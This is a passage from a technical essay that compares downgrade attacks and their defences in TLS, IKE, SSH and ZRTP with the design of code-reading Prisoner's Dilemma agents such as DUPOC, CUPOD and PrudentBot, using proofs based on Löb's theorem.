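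An attacker guesses the password and obtains a commitment to a perfectly cooperative program. The attacker shows both to a third party's agent but runs a defector instead. The agent's only recognizer is a proof search, and it has no fallback or leftover code. It finds a correct proof that the program it was shown cooperates, so it cooperates with the defector and gets 0. The nearest parallel is the QUIC variant of DROWN, in which an attacker uses an old service to produce a signature that a modern client will trust. The agent's designer could not have prevented this by refusing every weak scheme, because the weak scheme belongs to somebody else.

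## The case that many options are safe if the choice is authenticated

The designers of TLS 1.3 removed every encryption algorithm that they considered outdated, as Rescorla explains. They kept several others because any algorithm may break one day, and nobody knows in advance which. A client still sends a list of algorithms, and the server chooses from it.

Suppose all browsers and servers supported only one cipher, and researchers broke it. Operators could either keep using the broken cipher or disconnect their visitors until everyone had installed a new one, which could take months because millions of machines don't update at the same time. If everyone already has another cipher installed, an operator can remove the broken one from the settings in a few minutes, and most visitors will never notice.

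The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads source code. If someone publishes a program that fools the agent's only recognizer, the agent can keep using the recognizer and get 0 from each exploiter, or switch it off and get 1 from everybody. An agent with a second scheme can switch off the first and still get 3 from honest counterparts that support the second.

Bhargavan and colleagues turn this into a design goal. Deactivating the settings that lead to one mode of a protocol should be enough to stop attacks on that mode. This is harder than it looks because the two sides of a connection have different owners. An operator can switch off a weak option at one end while the other end still accepts it, and during a changeover both ends may accept it for years. Designers who want to keep several options must therefore ensure that an attacker cannot influence the choice among them.

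### A signature that covers the choice but not the offer

Bhargavan and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a protocol called SIGMA-N, which adds a simple way to negotiate the Diffie–Hellman group to SIGMA, a respected design for authenticated key exchange. Two parties, A and B, each have a long-term signing key that the other trusts. Both support a strong group and a weak one, and prefer the strong one.

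1. A sends the list of groups it supports.
2. B picks a group G from the list and sends its name along with g^y.
3. A sends g^x and a signature over G, g^y and g^x.
4. B sends a signature over G, g^x and g^y.

Both parties derive their keys from g^(xy). In steps 3 and 4, each also sends a MAC of its own name under one of the new keys.

An attacker between them only needs to change the first message, deleting the strong group from A's list. B then sees only the weak group in the list and picks it. A accepts this choice because it did offer the weak group, and B might be an old machine. Both signatures are genuine and cover the weak group, so they match. The MACs also match because the two sides share a key. The attacker forwards everything else unchanged, records the encrypted traffic, and later computes y from g^y.

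This is easier than Logjam, in which the attacker had to break the key while the client waited. Here the attacker has nothing to forge, so they can take a month to break the key.

To prevent this attack, A signs its list, and B signs both the list it received and its choice. If the attacker deletes the strong group, B signs "weak" as both the list and the choice. A checks that signature against the list it sent, "strong, weak", and the check fails. To succeed, the attacker would have to forge B's signature, and breaking the weak group doesn't help with that because B's signing key doesn't depend on the group.

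So authentication alone is not enough, and what it covers matters. Kohlweiss, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Downgrade Resilience in Key Exchange*, the slides for a talk on the same research, that ordinary authentication guarantees that two parties agree on their mode if that mode is strong, but doesn't guarantee that they end up with a strong one.

### What downgrade resilience means exactly

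The formal definition in the paper by Bhargavan and colleagues has four ingredients:

- **Configurations.** The initiator, which sends the first message, has a configuration cfg_I, and the responder has cfg_R. A configuration contains the options a party accepts, its preferences among them, and the public keys it trusts.
- **The right answer.** Nego is a function that takes the two configurations and gives the mode that the parties would reach if nobody interfered. In the example, Nego(cfg_I, cfg_R) is the mode with the strong group.
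- **Protected pairs.** DP, the downgrade-protection predicate, is true of those pairs of configurations for which the protocol promises protection.
- **Partners.** Two sessions are partnered if they have opposite roles and the same unique identifier. In TLS, the pair of random numbers from the two hello messages can serve as the identifier.

A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of bringing about an exception to this rule:

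*If DP(cfg_I, cfg_R) holds and a partnered session completes, then its mode is Nego(cfg_I, cfg_R).*

Two honest parties with suitable settings either connect in the mode those settings call for or don't connect. No protocol can prevent an attacker from blocking the connection.

DP is necessary because no protocol can protect every pair. If both parties accept an option that is completely broken, including its signatures, the attacker can forge anything that would have revealed the downgrade. How much protection a protocol gives therefore depends on how many pairs its DP can include. For SIGMA-N as it stands, DP can include only pairs with at most one group in common, which leaves nothing to negotiate. If both parties sign the offer, the number of weak groups they share no longer matters.

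A second condition, negotiation correctness, requires that a party never end up in a mode its own settings exclude. Clients vulnerable to FREAK violated this condition by accepting export keys they had not asked for.

The definition also leads to a theorem that gives the relaxed view its most direct support in the literature on TLS. Suppose a protocol is downgrade secure, and two parties support some broken modes but rank them so low that they would never choose them on their own. Bhargavan and colleagues prove that, for protected configurations, these modes don't weaken authentication, even with an attacker on the network. They prove a matching result for the secrecy of the keys. The broken modes are still in the software and still breakable in principle, but the attacker cannot get two such parties to use them.

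### Three ways to protect the choice

Bhargavan and colleagues found three patterns in deployed protocols, and each has its own way of failing.

One way to authenticate the choice is for both parties to use long-term keys to sign every message that affects it. SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines, is the standard example. The protection doesn't depend on the mode the parties choose, because the signing keys existed before the negotiation began. It fails if the signature doesn't cover part of the negotiation, as in SIGMA-N and Logjam, or if the attacker can defeat the signature itself. Signing the whole exchange also leaves proof that a party took part, so some protocols avoid such signatures to let users plausibly deny having talked to each other.

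The parties can negotiate without protection, establish a shared key, and then use it to confirm that they saw the same messages, as TLS does with its Finished messages. This takes little computation and needs no additional signatures, but it fails if the attacker can break the new keys in time to forge the confirmation, as in Logjam.

A party can defend against downgrades by refusing, or declining to trust, any mode that is not on a list of modes known to be strong. Bhargavan and colleagues prove that this works if every mode that can result from the party's configuration authenticates the exchange securely. It is difficult to make the list precise enough. False Start, the feature that lets a browser send its first request early, relied on a list of approved cipher suites. A suite's name did not specify the size of the Diffie–Hellman prime, so an approved suite could still come with a 512-bit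 prime.

Under the third pattern, a party lists only strong modes, so it can no longer communicate with old machines and loses some of the compatibility that supporters of the relaxed view hope to keep. The first two patterns let it accept weak modes from partners that have nothing better.

### What five protocols left out

To test which protocols meet the definition, Bhargavan and colleagues reduced each one to a core containing only the messages and checks that affect the choice. They proved that any successful downgrade of a full protocol also works against a correctly extracted core, so a proof that the core resists downgrades also covers the full protocol. Some attacks on a core, however, fail against the full protocol. The results below are for the standards as written in early 2016.

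| Protocol | Purpose | What the protection leaves out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSHv2, with public-key login | Remote login | Nothing that affects the choice of algorithms | Downgrade secure |
| IKEv2 | Setting up encrypted tunnels between networks | The responder's signature omits the initiator's offer | An attacker can delete strong options |
| ZRTP | Encrypted internet calls | The final comparison omits the protocol version | An attacker can force an older version |
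| TLS 1.0 to 1.2 | Web traffic | The server's signature omits the cipher suite | Secure only if the settings rule out weak algorithms |
| TLS 1.3, Draft 10 | Web traffic | Older versions, and messages before a retry | Three ways to downgrade |

SSHv2 did best. Both sides sign a hash of everything that goes into the choice, so its protection depends only on honest signing keys, a sound hash function and sound signatures, not on a strong key exchange. The protection also holds whatever else the other side supports, so a careful client is protected even when it talks to a careless server. However, the proof assumes a server that insists on public-key login, and it doesn't cover an attacker who steers the parties from public keys to passwords.

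IKEv2 has almost the same gap as SIGMA-N, but the attack takes an extra step. The initiator signs its offer, so the responder would notice if the offer had been changed. The attacker therefore withholds the initiator's signature and logs in to the responder under another name. The responder's signature covers its choice of the weak group, but not the offer or its partner's name, so the initiator accepts the signature when the attacker passes it on. The attacker also has to break the weak group during the exchange. Bhargavan and colleagues describe an example with a 768-bit group and call it "arguably feasible".

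The predecessor, IKEv1, has the opposite gap. In the variant that Bhargavan and colleagues examined most closely, the two sides authenticate the offer but not the choice, so an attacker can replace the responder's choice with any weaker option on the initiator's list. The choice between the two versions is also unprotected. An initiator tries IKEv2 and, if that fails, falls back to IKEv1. The IKEv2 standard acknowledges this problem and recommends that a machine log the event.

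ZRTP has no certificates. Instead, the two callers read a short string to each other, often only 16 bits, and if the strings match, they assume that nobody is intercepting the call. Their software calculates the string from most of the handshake but leaves out the negotiation of versions and options. Callers can therefore end up on an old version and still read out matching strings. Including all the negotiation messages in the calculation fixes this.

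For TLS 1.0 to 1.2, the analysis confirmed what Logjam had shown. A client is protected if it accepts only strong groups and algorithms, or if it knows that the server uses its key only with strong ones. Both conditions leave little room for keeping weak options.

Four of the five designs in the table fell short, although their designers were specialists and all four already had some form of negotiation check. This is a problem for the relaxed view, which depends on the check being complete. But every gap had a short, specific remedy, usually to sign or hash one more item. Designers can look for such omissions before anyone attacks, whereas they can't know when a cipher might break.

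### Marking a retry as a retry

POODLE showed that even a complete check of one handshake does not protect a browser that retries with older versions. The POODLE advisory proposed a remedy, which *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) turned into a standard. When a client retries with a lower version than the highest it supports, it tells the server by adding a dummy entry, TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, to its list of cipher suites. No server can choose this entry, because it doesn't stand for any algorithm, and old servers ignore it because they don't recognise it.

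Against an attacker who breaks connections, it works like this:

1. The browser offers TLS 1.2. The attacker breaks the connection.
2. The browser offers TLS 1.1 and adds the dummy entry.
3. The server supports TLS 1.2. It sees a client that claims to be falling back to a version below the server's best, concludes that the fallback was unnecessary, and ends the connection with an error named "inappropriate_fallback".

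A server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.1 continues the handshake as usual. If the attacker deleted the dummy entry, the Finished check would reveal the change because the entry is part of the ClientHello.

In *Modelling ciphersuite and version negotiation in the TLS protocol*, Dowling and Stebila compared three ways of choosing a version. They proved that with the standard method and no retries, an attacker who forces a worse version must also be able to break that version's authentication. This is false with retries, because an attacker can force a worse version just by injecting a few error messages. It is true again with both retries and the dummy entry.

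This result is compatible with the finding that TLS 1.2 isn't downgrade secure because the two rest on different assumptions. Dowling and Stebila assume that each version and cipher suite has its own long-term key and that its authentication is secure. This rules out attacks like Logjam, in which an attacker presents a signature made for one suite under another. However, they knew of no web server software that let operators configure separate keys in this way. Their theorem therefore shows that the dummy entry repairs the damage from retries, but not that the servers of the time were safe.

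Dowling and Stebila also found a case in which the dummy entry blocks an honest connection. Suppose a user has enabled TLS 1.2 and 1.0 but not 1.1. The browser offers 1.2 to a server that supports only 1.1 and 1.0, and the server returns an error. The browser then falls back to 1.0 and adds the dummy entry. The server rejects the retry as unnecessary because its own best version is 1.1, even though 1.0 is the best version the two have in common. Dowling and Stebila suggest that the client send a separate signal for each version it supports, so that the server has the full list.

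Moeller and Langley say the dummy entry is no substitute for proper version negotiation. They recommend that clients send it but do not require it, because a client trying out a new version may prefer to fall back smoothly rather than fail to connect. The IETF document that deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 also made their standard obsolete.

### How TLS 1.3 protects the choice

Draft 10 of TLS 1.3 already had the most important improvement, a server signature over the full transcript. A client that accepted only strong signatures could no longer end up with a weaker cipher suite within TLS 1.3. But Bhargavan and colleagues found three ways around this protection. An attacker could change the negotiation so that the parties used TLS 1.2, and then attack that version. An attacker could also break off the TLS 1.3 connections and wait for the client to retry with 1.2. The dummy entry did not reliably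 prevent this, because an attacker who can forge the Finished messages of TLS 1.2 can delete the entry and hide the deletion. The third way used a feature of TLS 1.3 itself, which lets a server answer a first offer with a request to try another group. Draft 10 restarted the transcript after such a request, so an attacker could interfere with the first attempt without the final signature covering it.

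Bhargavan and colleagues worked with the designers of TLS 1.3 to propose two fixes, which went into Draft 11. The first keeps the messages sent before a retry in the transcript, so the signature covers them.

The second had to solve a harder problem, because if an attacker gets the parties to use TLS 1.2, they also use its signature, which covers neither the version nor the cipher suite. The better signature in TLS 1.3 can't protect them then, and Kohlweiss and colleagues note that the Finished messages can't either. But the signature in the older versions does cover the server's random number, at least when the server signs a fresh Diffie–Hellman value. So the server can put information about the highest version it supports there, and old clients will treat it as more random bytes.

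In the current specification, Rescorla prescribes a fixed marker. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but is about to use TLS 1.2 must set the last 8 of the 32 bytes of its random number to

44 4F 57 4E 47 52 44 01.

The first seven bytes spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. The last byte is 01 for TLS 1.2 and 00 for earlier versions, which the specification forbids anyway. A client that supports TLS 1.3 but receives an answer in TLS 1.2 must check for this marker. If the marker is present, both sides support TLS 1.3 and somebody must have interfered, so the client ends the connection. An attacker who replaces the marker invalidates the server's signature and can't repair it by breaking a weak group.

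For the version with both remedies, Bhargavan and colleagues prove that a client that supports a range of versions up to TLS 1.3 is as well protected against downgrades as one that supports only TLS 1.3, provided that the server also uses the remedies. This is almost enough to support the relaxed view, since a client can keep old versions available for old partners without being exposed to downgrades when it talks to a modern server.

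The theorem for TLS 1.3 also makes clear what the protection depends on. With n sessions and a server random number of 24 bytes, or 192 bits, the attacker's chance of forcing a downgrade is at most

n² / 2¹⁹³ + the chance of finding a hash collision + the chance of forging a signature.

The first term is the chance that two server sessions pick the same random number. For a trillion sessions, or about 2⁴⁰, it is 2⁻¹¹³, which is small enough to ignore. No term depends on the strength of the Diffie–Hellman group, so an attack like Logjam would not work. But the protection now depends entirely on hashes and signatures.

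### Where the protection gives out

A server does not sign the whole transcript directly. It signs a hash of it, so two transcripts with the same hash have the same signature. MD5 is an old hash function for which attackers can find such pairs, and some TLS 1.2 software still accepted signatures based on it. Kohlweiss and colleagues sketch how an attacker could exploit this. The client sends m₁, the attacker changes it to m₁′, the server answers with m₂, and the attacker changes that to m₂′. If the attacker picks the changes so that

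MD5(m₁, m₂′) = MD5(m₁′, m₂),

then the server's signature on its own transcript is also valid for the client's. Signing the complete offer achieves nothing in this case. Rescorla's specification therefore bars MD5 signatures, even when software that supports TLS 1.3 uses TLS 1.2. For the check to be reliable, the options for signatures and hashes need the third pattern, a list that contains only strong ones. The relaxed view can tolerate weak ciphers and weak groups, but it cannot tolerate weakness in the mechanism that authenticates the choice.

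Rescorla says that the marker gives no downgrade protection in the ordinary RSA key exchange described earlier. The server does not sign its random number in that exchange, so an attacker can overwrite the marker, leaving only the Finished check. TLS 1.3 no longer includes this method, but a client may still accept it in TLS 1.2. A related condition of the theorems is that a server never uses the same RSA key for both signing and encryption. They therefore do not cover the QUIC variant of DROWN, in which an attacker used an old decryption service to forge signatures.

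Finally, the marker protects only those who implement it. A closed Mozilla bug report records a test in which a server left out the marker when it negotiated TLS 1.0 and 1.1. This mistake has no visible effect, because every honest connection still works. Checks added later can also introduce new weaknesses. Bhargavan and colleagues recall that clients once included their newest version number in the secret they encrypted for the server, to defend against version downgrades. Many servers then revealed whether the number was correct, which gave attackers a way to decrypt other people's secrets.

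### Two honest agents with several schemes

The definition carries over to agents only after a change to the agent. The multi-scheme cooperator defined earlier never settles on one scheme, so there is no choice to authenticate. An agent that follows the protocol designers' advice would first settle on one scheme and then run only the recognizer for that scheme:

```
NegotiatingAgent(opponent, own_list, their_list):
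    if a signature does not match the messages sent and received:
        return Defect
    scheme = Nego(own_list, their_list)
    if recognizer[scheme] accepts opponent:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

Let cfg_A and cfg_B be the settings of two such agents. Each contains the schemes an agent supports, in order of preference, and the keys it trusts. Nego(cfg_A, cfg_B) is the scheme they would use if nobody interfered, for example the strictest one that both support. The agents are downgrade resilient if the following rule holds whatever an outsider does to their messages:

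*If both agents are honest, DP(cfg_A, cfg_B) holds and an agent completes the negotiation, then it uses the scheme Nego(cfg_A, cfg_B).*

Suppose two charities' agents, A and B, both support a strict scheme and a lax one. The strict scheme requires a proof that the other agent's program will cooperate, and the other charity must have signed the program's text. The lax scheme, which dates from earlier projects, accepts any unsigned program that cooperates in a hundred trial games. If the choice of scheme isn't authenticated, an outsider can delete the strict scheme from the list A sends to B. B then agrees to the lax scheme and sends its program. The outsider replaces that program with one that cooperates in the trial games and then defects, so A cooperates and gets a payoff of 0.

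If B also signs the list it received and the scheme it chose, A notices that the list is too short and defects, so the outsider's program gains nothing. Both charities can then keep the lax scheme for their old partners without endangering their dealings with each other.

The protocol failures suggest that signing a label such as "proof search" would not be enough, just as the name of a cipher suite was too coarse for False Start. Proof search with contradictory axioms accepts every program, because contradictory axioms prove everything. An outsider who could change the axioms without changing the label could therefore get any program accepted, much as an attacker could weaken a connection by making it use a 512-bit prime. The signed list has to state the axioms, the length limit and every other parameter that affects the recognizer's answer.

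The guarantee is weaker for agents than for browsers. The definition applies only to sessions that complete, and one party may complete before the other. In the repaired version of SIGMA-N, B finishes as soon as it has A's signature, and then sends its own. If the attacker blocks that last message, A never finishes. A browser can then reload the page, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, B may already have cooperated when A, lacking a valid signature, defects, which leaves B with 0. Another confirmation message would only shift the problem to whoever sends it. Agents would need some way to make their moves take effect together, such as a third party that holds both payments until both signatures have arrived.

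The definition also assumes that both parties report their settings truthfully. Nego takes the parties' real configurations as input, and an honest party sends a list that reflects its own. If B supports the strict scheme but sends and signs a list with only the lax one, the signature is still valid, the transcripts agree, and Nego applied to the two lists gives the lax scheme. The signature proves that nobody shortened B's list on the way to A, but not that B listed every scheme it supports.

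## The case that the precedent fails when each recognizer is sound

B's incomplete list would do no harm if every scheme on A's own list were sound, because A would have no broken option that an attacker could steer it towards. Even if B claimed to support only the laxest scheme, the recognizer for that scheme would accept B's program only if it really cooperates with A. TLS never had this safety because a 512-bit prime is breakable even when two parties agree on it honestly, so protocol designers had to protect the choice.

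### Why the number of recognizers doesn't matter

The claim behind this view is short:

*If every recognizer in an agent M accepts only programs that cooperate with M, then no program can exploit M.*

Suppose M cooperates with a program p. M cooperates only if at least one of its recognizers accepts the opponent, so some recognizer R accepted p. R is sound, so p(M) = Cooperate. Therefore, whenever M cooperates, its opponent does too.

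The proof does not depend on how many recognizers M has, the order in which it runs them, or how strict each one is. The set of programs that can exploit M is still the union of the sets Eᵢ, as in the pessimistic case, but each Eᵢ is empty when its recognizer is sound, so the union is empty too. An attacker can still write p to suit whichever recognizer looks easiest, but p will pass only if it cooperates.

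One unsound recognizer is enough to undo this, because a rejection by the others doesn't block its acceptance.

The converse also holds. If nobody can exploit M, each of its recognizers must be sound, since M cooperates with every program that any of them accepts. So for agents that don't act at random, "every recognizer is sound" and "nobody can exploit the agent" are equivalent, which makes the theorem close to a restatement of the definition. It doesn't help a designer find out whether a particular recognizer is sound. A pessimist can also accept it without changing their mind, because the dispute is about whether anyone can keep all the sets empty.

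The definition is also easy to misapply. It requires accepted programs to cooperate with the whole agent, and two natural ways of building a multi-scheme agent do not account for this.

### A copied test

The first is the mistake mentioned earlier, in which a designer pastes DUPOC's test unchanged into a larger agent:

```
CopiedTest(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(DUPOC) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
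    (further recognizers)
    return Defect
```

An attacker can answer with this program:

```
OnlyDUPOC(opponent):
    if opponent is identical to DUPOC:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

The game then goes as follows:

1. CopiedTest looks for a proof that OnlyDUPOC cooperates with DUPOC. The proof is easy, because it only has to compare DUPOC's text with itself.
2. CopiedTest finds the proof and cooperates.
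3. OnlyDUPOC compares CopiedTest's text with DUPOC's, finds a difference and defects. It gets 4 and CopiedTest gets 0.

OnlyDUPOC cooperates with the real DUPOC, and both get 3. The same test on the same program is safe for one agent to use but makes the other lose its entire payoff.

Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, an agent that consists only of the copied test and takes the same action as DUPOC against every opponent. They also prove that no "modal agent" can exploit it. Modal agents, such as DUPOC and PrudentBot, are programs that choose an action using only what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour. To exploit JustBot, a program has to examine how JustBot's code is written. A designer could therefore test JustBot against any number of modal agents without seeing the flaw.

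Barasz and colleagues add that we shouldn't expect a JustBot to arise naturally. That seems too optimistic for agents with several schemes, because copying a trusted piece of code into a larger program is enough to produce one, and programmers do that routinely. Programs like OnlyDUPOC aren't far-fetched either. Filan realised after a tournament that players could have gained by submitting extra programs that cooperated only with the player's own favourite program.

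The repair, as mentioned earlier, is to search for a proof about the whole agent:

```
M(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(M) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    (further recognizers)
    return Defect
```

OnlyDUPOC defects against M, so this test rejects it and, if the further recognizers are sound, both players get 1.

The repaired test also keeps working when the designer adds a recognizer. The addition changes M's text, and a program that cooperated with the old text may defect against the new one. The repaired test accounts for this because its "M" always means the current text of the whole agent. A test that quoted the old text would become another copied test.

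### The repaired agent still cooperates

M still cooperates with its own copy, by the same argument from Löb's theorem that shows two copies of DUPOC cooperate. The additional recognizers don't invalidate the argument, because they can only add reasons to cooperate, and one is enough.

The argument for M against DUPOC uses two statements, A, "M(DUPOC) = Cooperate", and B, "DUPOC(M) = Cooperate". It adapts the argument that Barasz and colleagues give for two versions of the same program with different code.

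1. M cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so Prov(B) implies A.
2. DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so Prov(A) implies B.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains everything needed for a proof of A and a proof of B. By steps 1 and 2, Prov(A and B) therefore implies A and B.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so Löb's theorem applies to the statement "A and B". PA proves it, and both programs cooperate.

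DUPOC's designer doesn't need to have heard of M or to know how many other recognizers it has.

For programs that stop searching at some length k, the argument relies on the limited version of Löb's theorem. To apply it, Critch and colleagues assume that a proof system can check its own proofs with effort proportional to their length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced this assumption with a theorem about one specific system. In that system, confirming a proof of length ℓ takes a second proof whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. This much weaker bound is still enough for two copies of DUPOC to cooperate when k is large. The researchers verified the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

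### A partner that accepts only its own copies

The copied test failed because it checked the wrong agent. A list of accepted texts can also fail if it includes the wrong text. As described earlier, an agent that lists the text of Cooperate with Copies will cooperate with that program and get 0.

Rewording the test doesn't help in this case. Cooperate with Copies cooperates only with copies of itself, so any other agent that accepts it gets 0. A sound recognizer has to reject it, and then both players get 1. M loses nothing by rejecting it, because the opponent is certain to defect, and M then gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

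A designer could make this mistake in an ordinary update. Suppose two charities both run Cooperate with Copies, and one adds a comment to its code, so the two texts no longer match. To keep cooperating with its partner, that charity also adds the old text to a list of programs to accept. Its new version now cooperates with the old one, but the old one defects against it. The charity gets 0 every time until its partner updates too. Backward compatibility in TLS doesn't have this problem, because an old server will connect to any client that offers an old version, whatever else the client supports.

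A list of texts can still be sound if every program on it returns the cooperation. Filan sketched an agent of this kind in the conversation with Oesterheld:

```
ListThenSimulate(opponent):
    if opponent is identical to ListThenSimulate:
        return Cooperate
    if opponent is identical to εGroundedFairBot:
        return Cooperate
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(ListThenSimulate)
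```

The first comparison is sound because a copy runs the same line and so also cooperates. The second is sound because ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's action, and its opponent here cooperates.

The two comparisons gain little, as Filan admitted, because one extra space in the opponent's text makes them fail. The agent then falls back on simulation, which would have led to cooperation anyway. The comparisons help mainly because they can avoid the long chain of calls that simulation needs when ε is small.

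### Four programs that already cooperate

Designers need a multi-scheme agent only if agents with one scheme each can't cooperate. For four of the five programs introduced at the start, they can, by the theorem of Oesterheld mentioned there. The exact statement is:

*If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, then any two of DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot_θ and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, and neither player could do better by switching to another program.*

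This covers ten pairings, including each program against its own copy. The easiest to follow is CIMCIC against ε-grounded FairBot. CIMCIC needs a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. The opponent either cooperates outright or does what CIMCIC does, so the proof follows from the code.

DUPOC has a harder task against the same opponent because it needs an unconditional proof that the opponent cooperates. Let P be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC. If PA proves P, DUPOC cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates either outright or by copying. So Prov(P) implies P, and Löb's theorem again gives a proof of P. Oesterheld explains these results by saying that playing against ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

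An agent that uses only DUPOC's test therefore cooperates both with programs that run simulations and with programs that prove conditional statements. It has no list of schemes for an attacker to shorten and no choice of scheme to authenticate. Separate recognizers would add code but no new partners among these four programs. TLS again has no equivalent, because a browser that supports only TLS 1.3 cannot connect to a server that supports only TLS 1.2.

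The condition on θ matters, though. PrudentBot_θ cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. Let ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95. Then:

- ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9. This is less than 0.95, so PrudentBot defects.
- ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the defection.
- PrudentBot gets 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 on average.
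- ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average.

Both would have got 3 with θ = 0.9. There was no attacker. The two designers both wanted cooperation but chose incompatible numbers.

DefectBot would also get 1.3 and leave its victim with 0.9. A loss of 0.1 points is modest, but such losses add up in an agent with several simulation tests. If m tests each draw their own random number, the agent cooperates with DefectBot with probability

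1 − (1 − ε)^m.

With ε = 0.05 and five tests, the agent cooperates with DefectBot about 23% of the time, and its owner's average falls from 1 to 0.77. With 22 tests, it cooperates more than two thirds of the time, and DefectBot gets more on average than the 3 points that honest cooperation would bring. So the number of recognizers matters if they are only nearly sound. In this case, the designer can keep the chances from adding up by drawing one random number for the whole agent.

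### What an extra sound recognizer can cost

A sound recognizer cannot make M exploitable, but it can make another agent stop cooperating with M. PrudentBot is the most likely to stop, because it cooperates with M only if it can prove in PA+1 that M defects against DefectBot. If M has several recognizers, PrudentBot has to prove that every one of them rejects DefectBot.

M's second recognizer could search for the same statement as the first, but with the stronger axioms of PA+1. It is sound as long as PA+1 proves only true statements. However, proving that it rejects DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore finds no proof and defects. M then cannot find a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and both get 1 instead of 3. Filan made the general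 point that it is hard for other agents to prove things about an agent whose proof system is too strong.

PrudentBot's designer can fix this particular case. Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot can use much stronger axioms for its second search, which lets it accept more programs without becoming easier to exploit.

Limits on proof length are a bigger problem, because Oesterheld's theorem mostly ignores them. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a PrudentBot that looks only at proofs of up to k symbols. They showed that when it plays DUPOC, CIMCIC or a copy of itself, the players either both cooperate or both defect, depending on the answer to an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be. The compatibility theorem is therefore less certain to hold for programs that could actually run, at least where PrudentBot is involved, though the safety of these programs doesn't depend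 on the answer.

### When the default is to cooperate

Every proof-based program so far defects if its search fails. Critch and colleagues also studied the opposite default in a program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of up to k characters shows
       "opponent(CUPOD(k)) = Defect":
        return Defect
    return Cooperate
```

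CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent defects. But it has no protection if it fails to find that proof, and it searches only proofs of at most k characters. With k = 10, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because the proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit in ten characters. With k = 10⁹, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

For large k, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the argument works for any two labels. If each program searches for a proof that the other outputs A, and outputs A when it finds one, both output A. A is "cooperate" for DUPOC and "defect" for CUPOD.

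Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but couldn't prove it. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. If so, DUPOC must be the defector, since no opponent can exploit it. This argument isn't a proof because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the two programs doesn't swap them inside the proof system that both programs use.

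Duclaux and colleagues solved this by choosing a proof system in which the exchange does work. It consists of PA and two extra symbols for the two actions. An axiom states that one of these symbols equals 0 and the other equals 1, and leaves open which is which. The proof then runs like this:

1. Take any proof in the system and exchange the two symbols throughout. Every step stays valid and the length stays the same. So a statement has a proof of up to k symbols exactly when its mirror image has one.
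2. The same exchange turns DUPOC(k)'s code into CUPOD(k)'s, and CUPOD(k)'s into DUPOC(k)'s. By step 1, the search of a program and the search of its mirror image succeed or fail together. Exchanging the actions in both players' code therefore reverses both players' actions.
3. Let a be DUPOC's action against CUPOD. Applying the exchange to both players shows that CUPOD's action against DUPOC is the opposite of a. Exactly one of them cooperates.
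4. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so CUPOD is the one that cooperates.

DUPOC gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0. This holds for every k in this proof system, provided both programs have the same k, so more computing power on both sides wouldn't help CUPOD.

For large k, the payoffs to the program in the left column are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
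| CUPOD | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The cautious default does at least as well as the trusting one against all four opponents.

DUPOC tries to prove that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD does cooperate, but only because its own search fails. Proving that a search fails can take a longer proof than any the search covers. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that looks for a proof, of up to k symbols, that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate, making the proven statement false. So it defects, but there is no proof of this within k symbols.

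CUPOD's test would be a dangerous recognizer, because a defector could pass it by making its code too complicated for a short proof. This is the trick described earlier against agents that fall back. Useless padding would probably be enough, because in the system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and that statement has to contain a name for the opponent's code. The same padding would not help a defector against an agent that defects by default.

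This also matters to honest designers. A strict recognizer can fairly easily accept a program that cooperates because one of its tests succeeded, but it may be unable to recognise, within its search limit, a program that cooperates because a test failed, even if that program cooperates with nearly everybody. Duclaux and colleagues examined one such program, which cooperates with every opponent except CUPOD. Whether DUPOC ever finds the proof that this program cooperates depends on the same kind of unsolved problem as the results for PrudentBot.

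The outcome of CUPOD against CIMCIC is also still unresolved. Critch and colleagues ruled out the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates, and Duclaux and colleagues reduced the other three to questions about the length of proofs. CIMCIC gets 3 if both cooperate, 4 if only CUPOD does, and 1 if both defect. CIMCIC's designer therefore knows that CUPOD can't exploit it, even without knowing which of these three will happen.

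## Whether the attacker is the counterpart or someone in between

CIMCIC's designer does not need to know who wrote the opposing program, because a sound recognizer accepts only programs that cooperate, whatever their authors intended. The protections in TLS are less general because they assume that the attacker sits between two honest parties. They do very little when one of the parties is the attacker.

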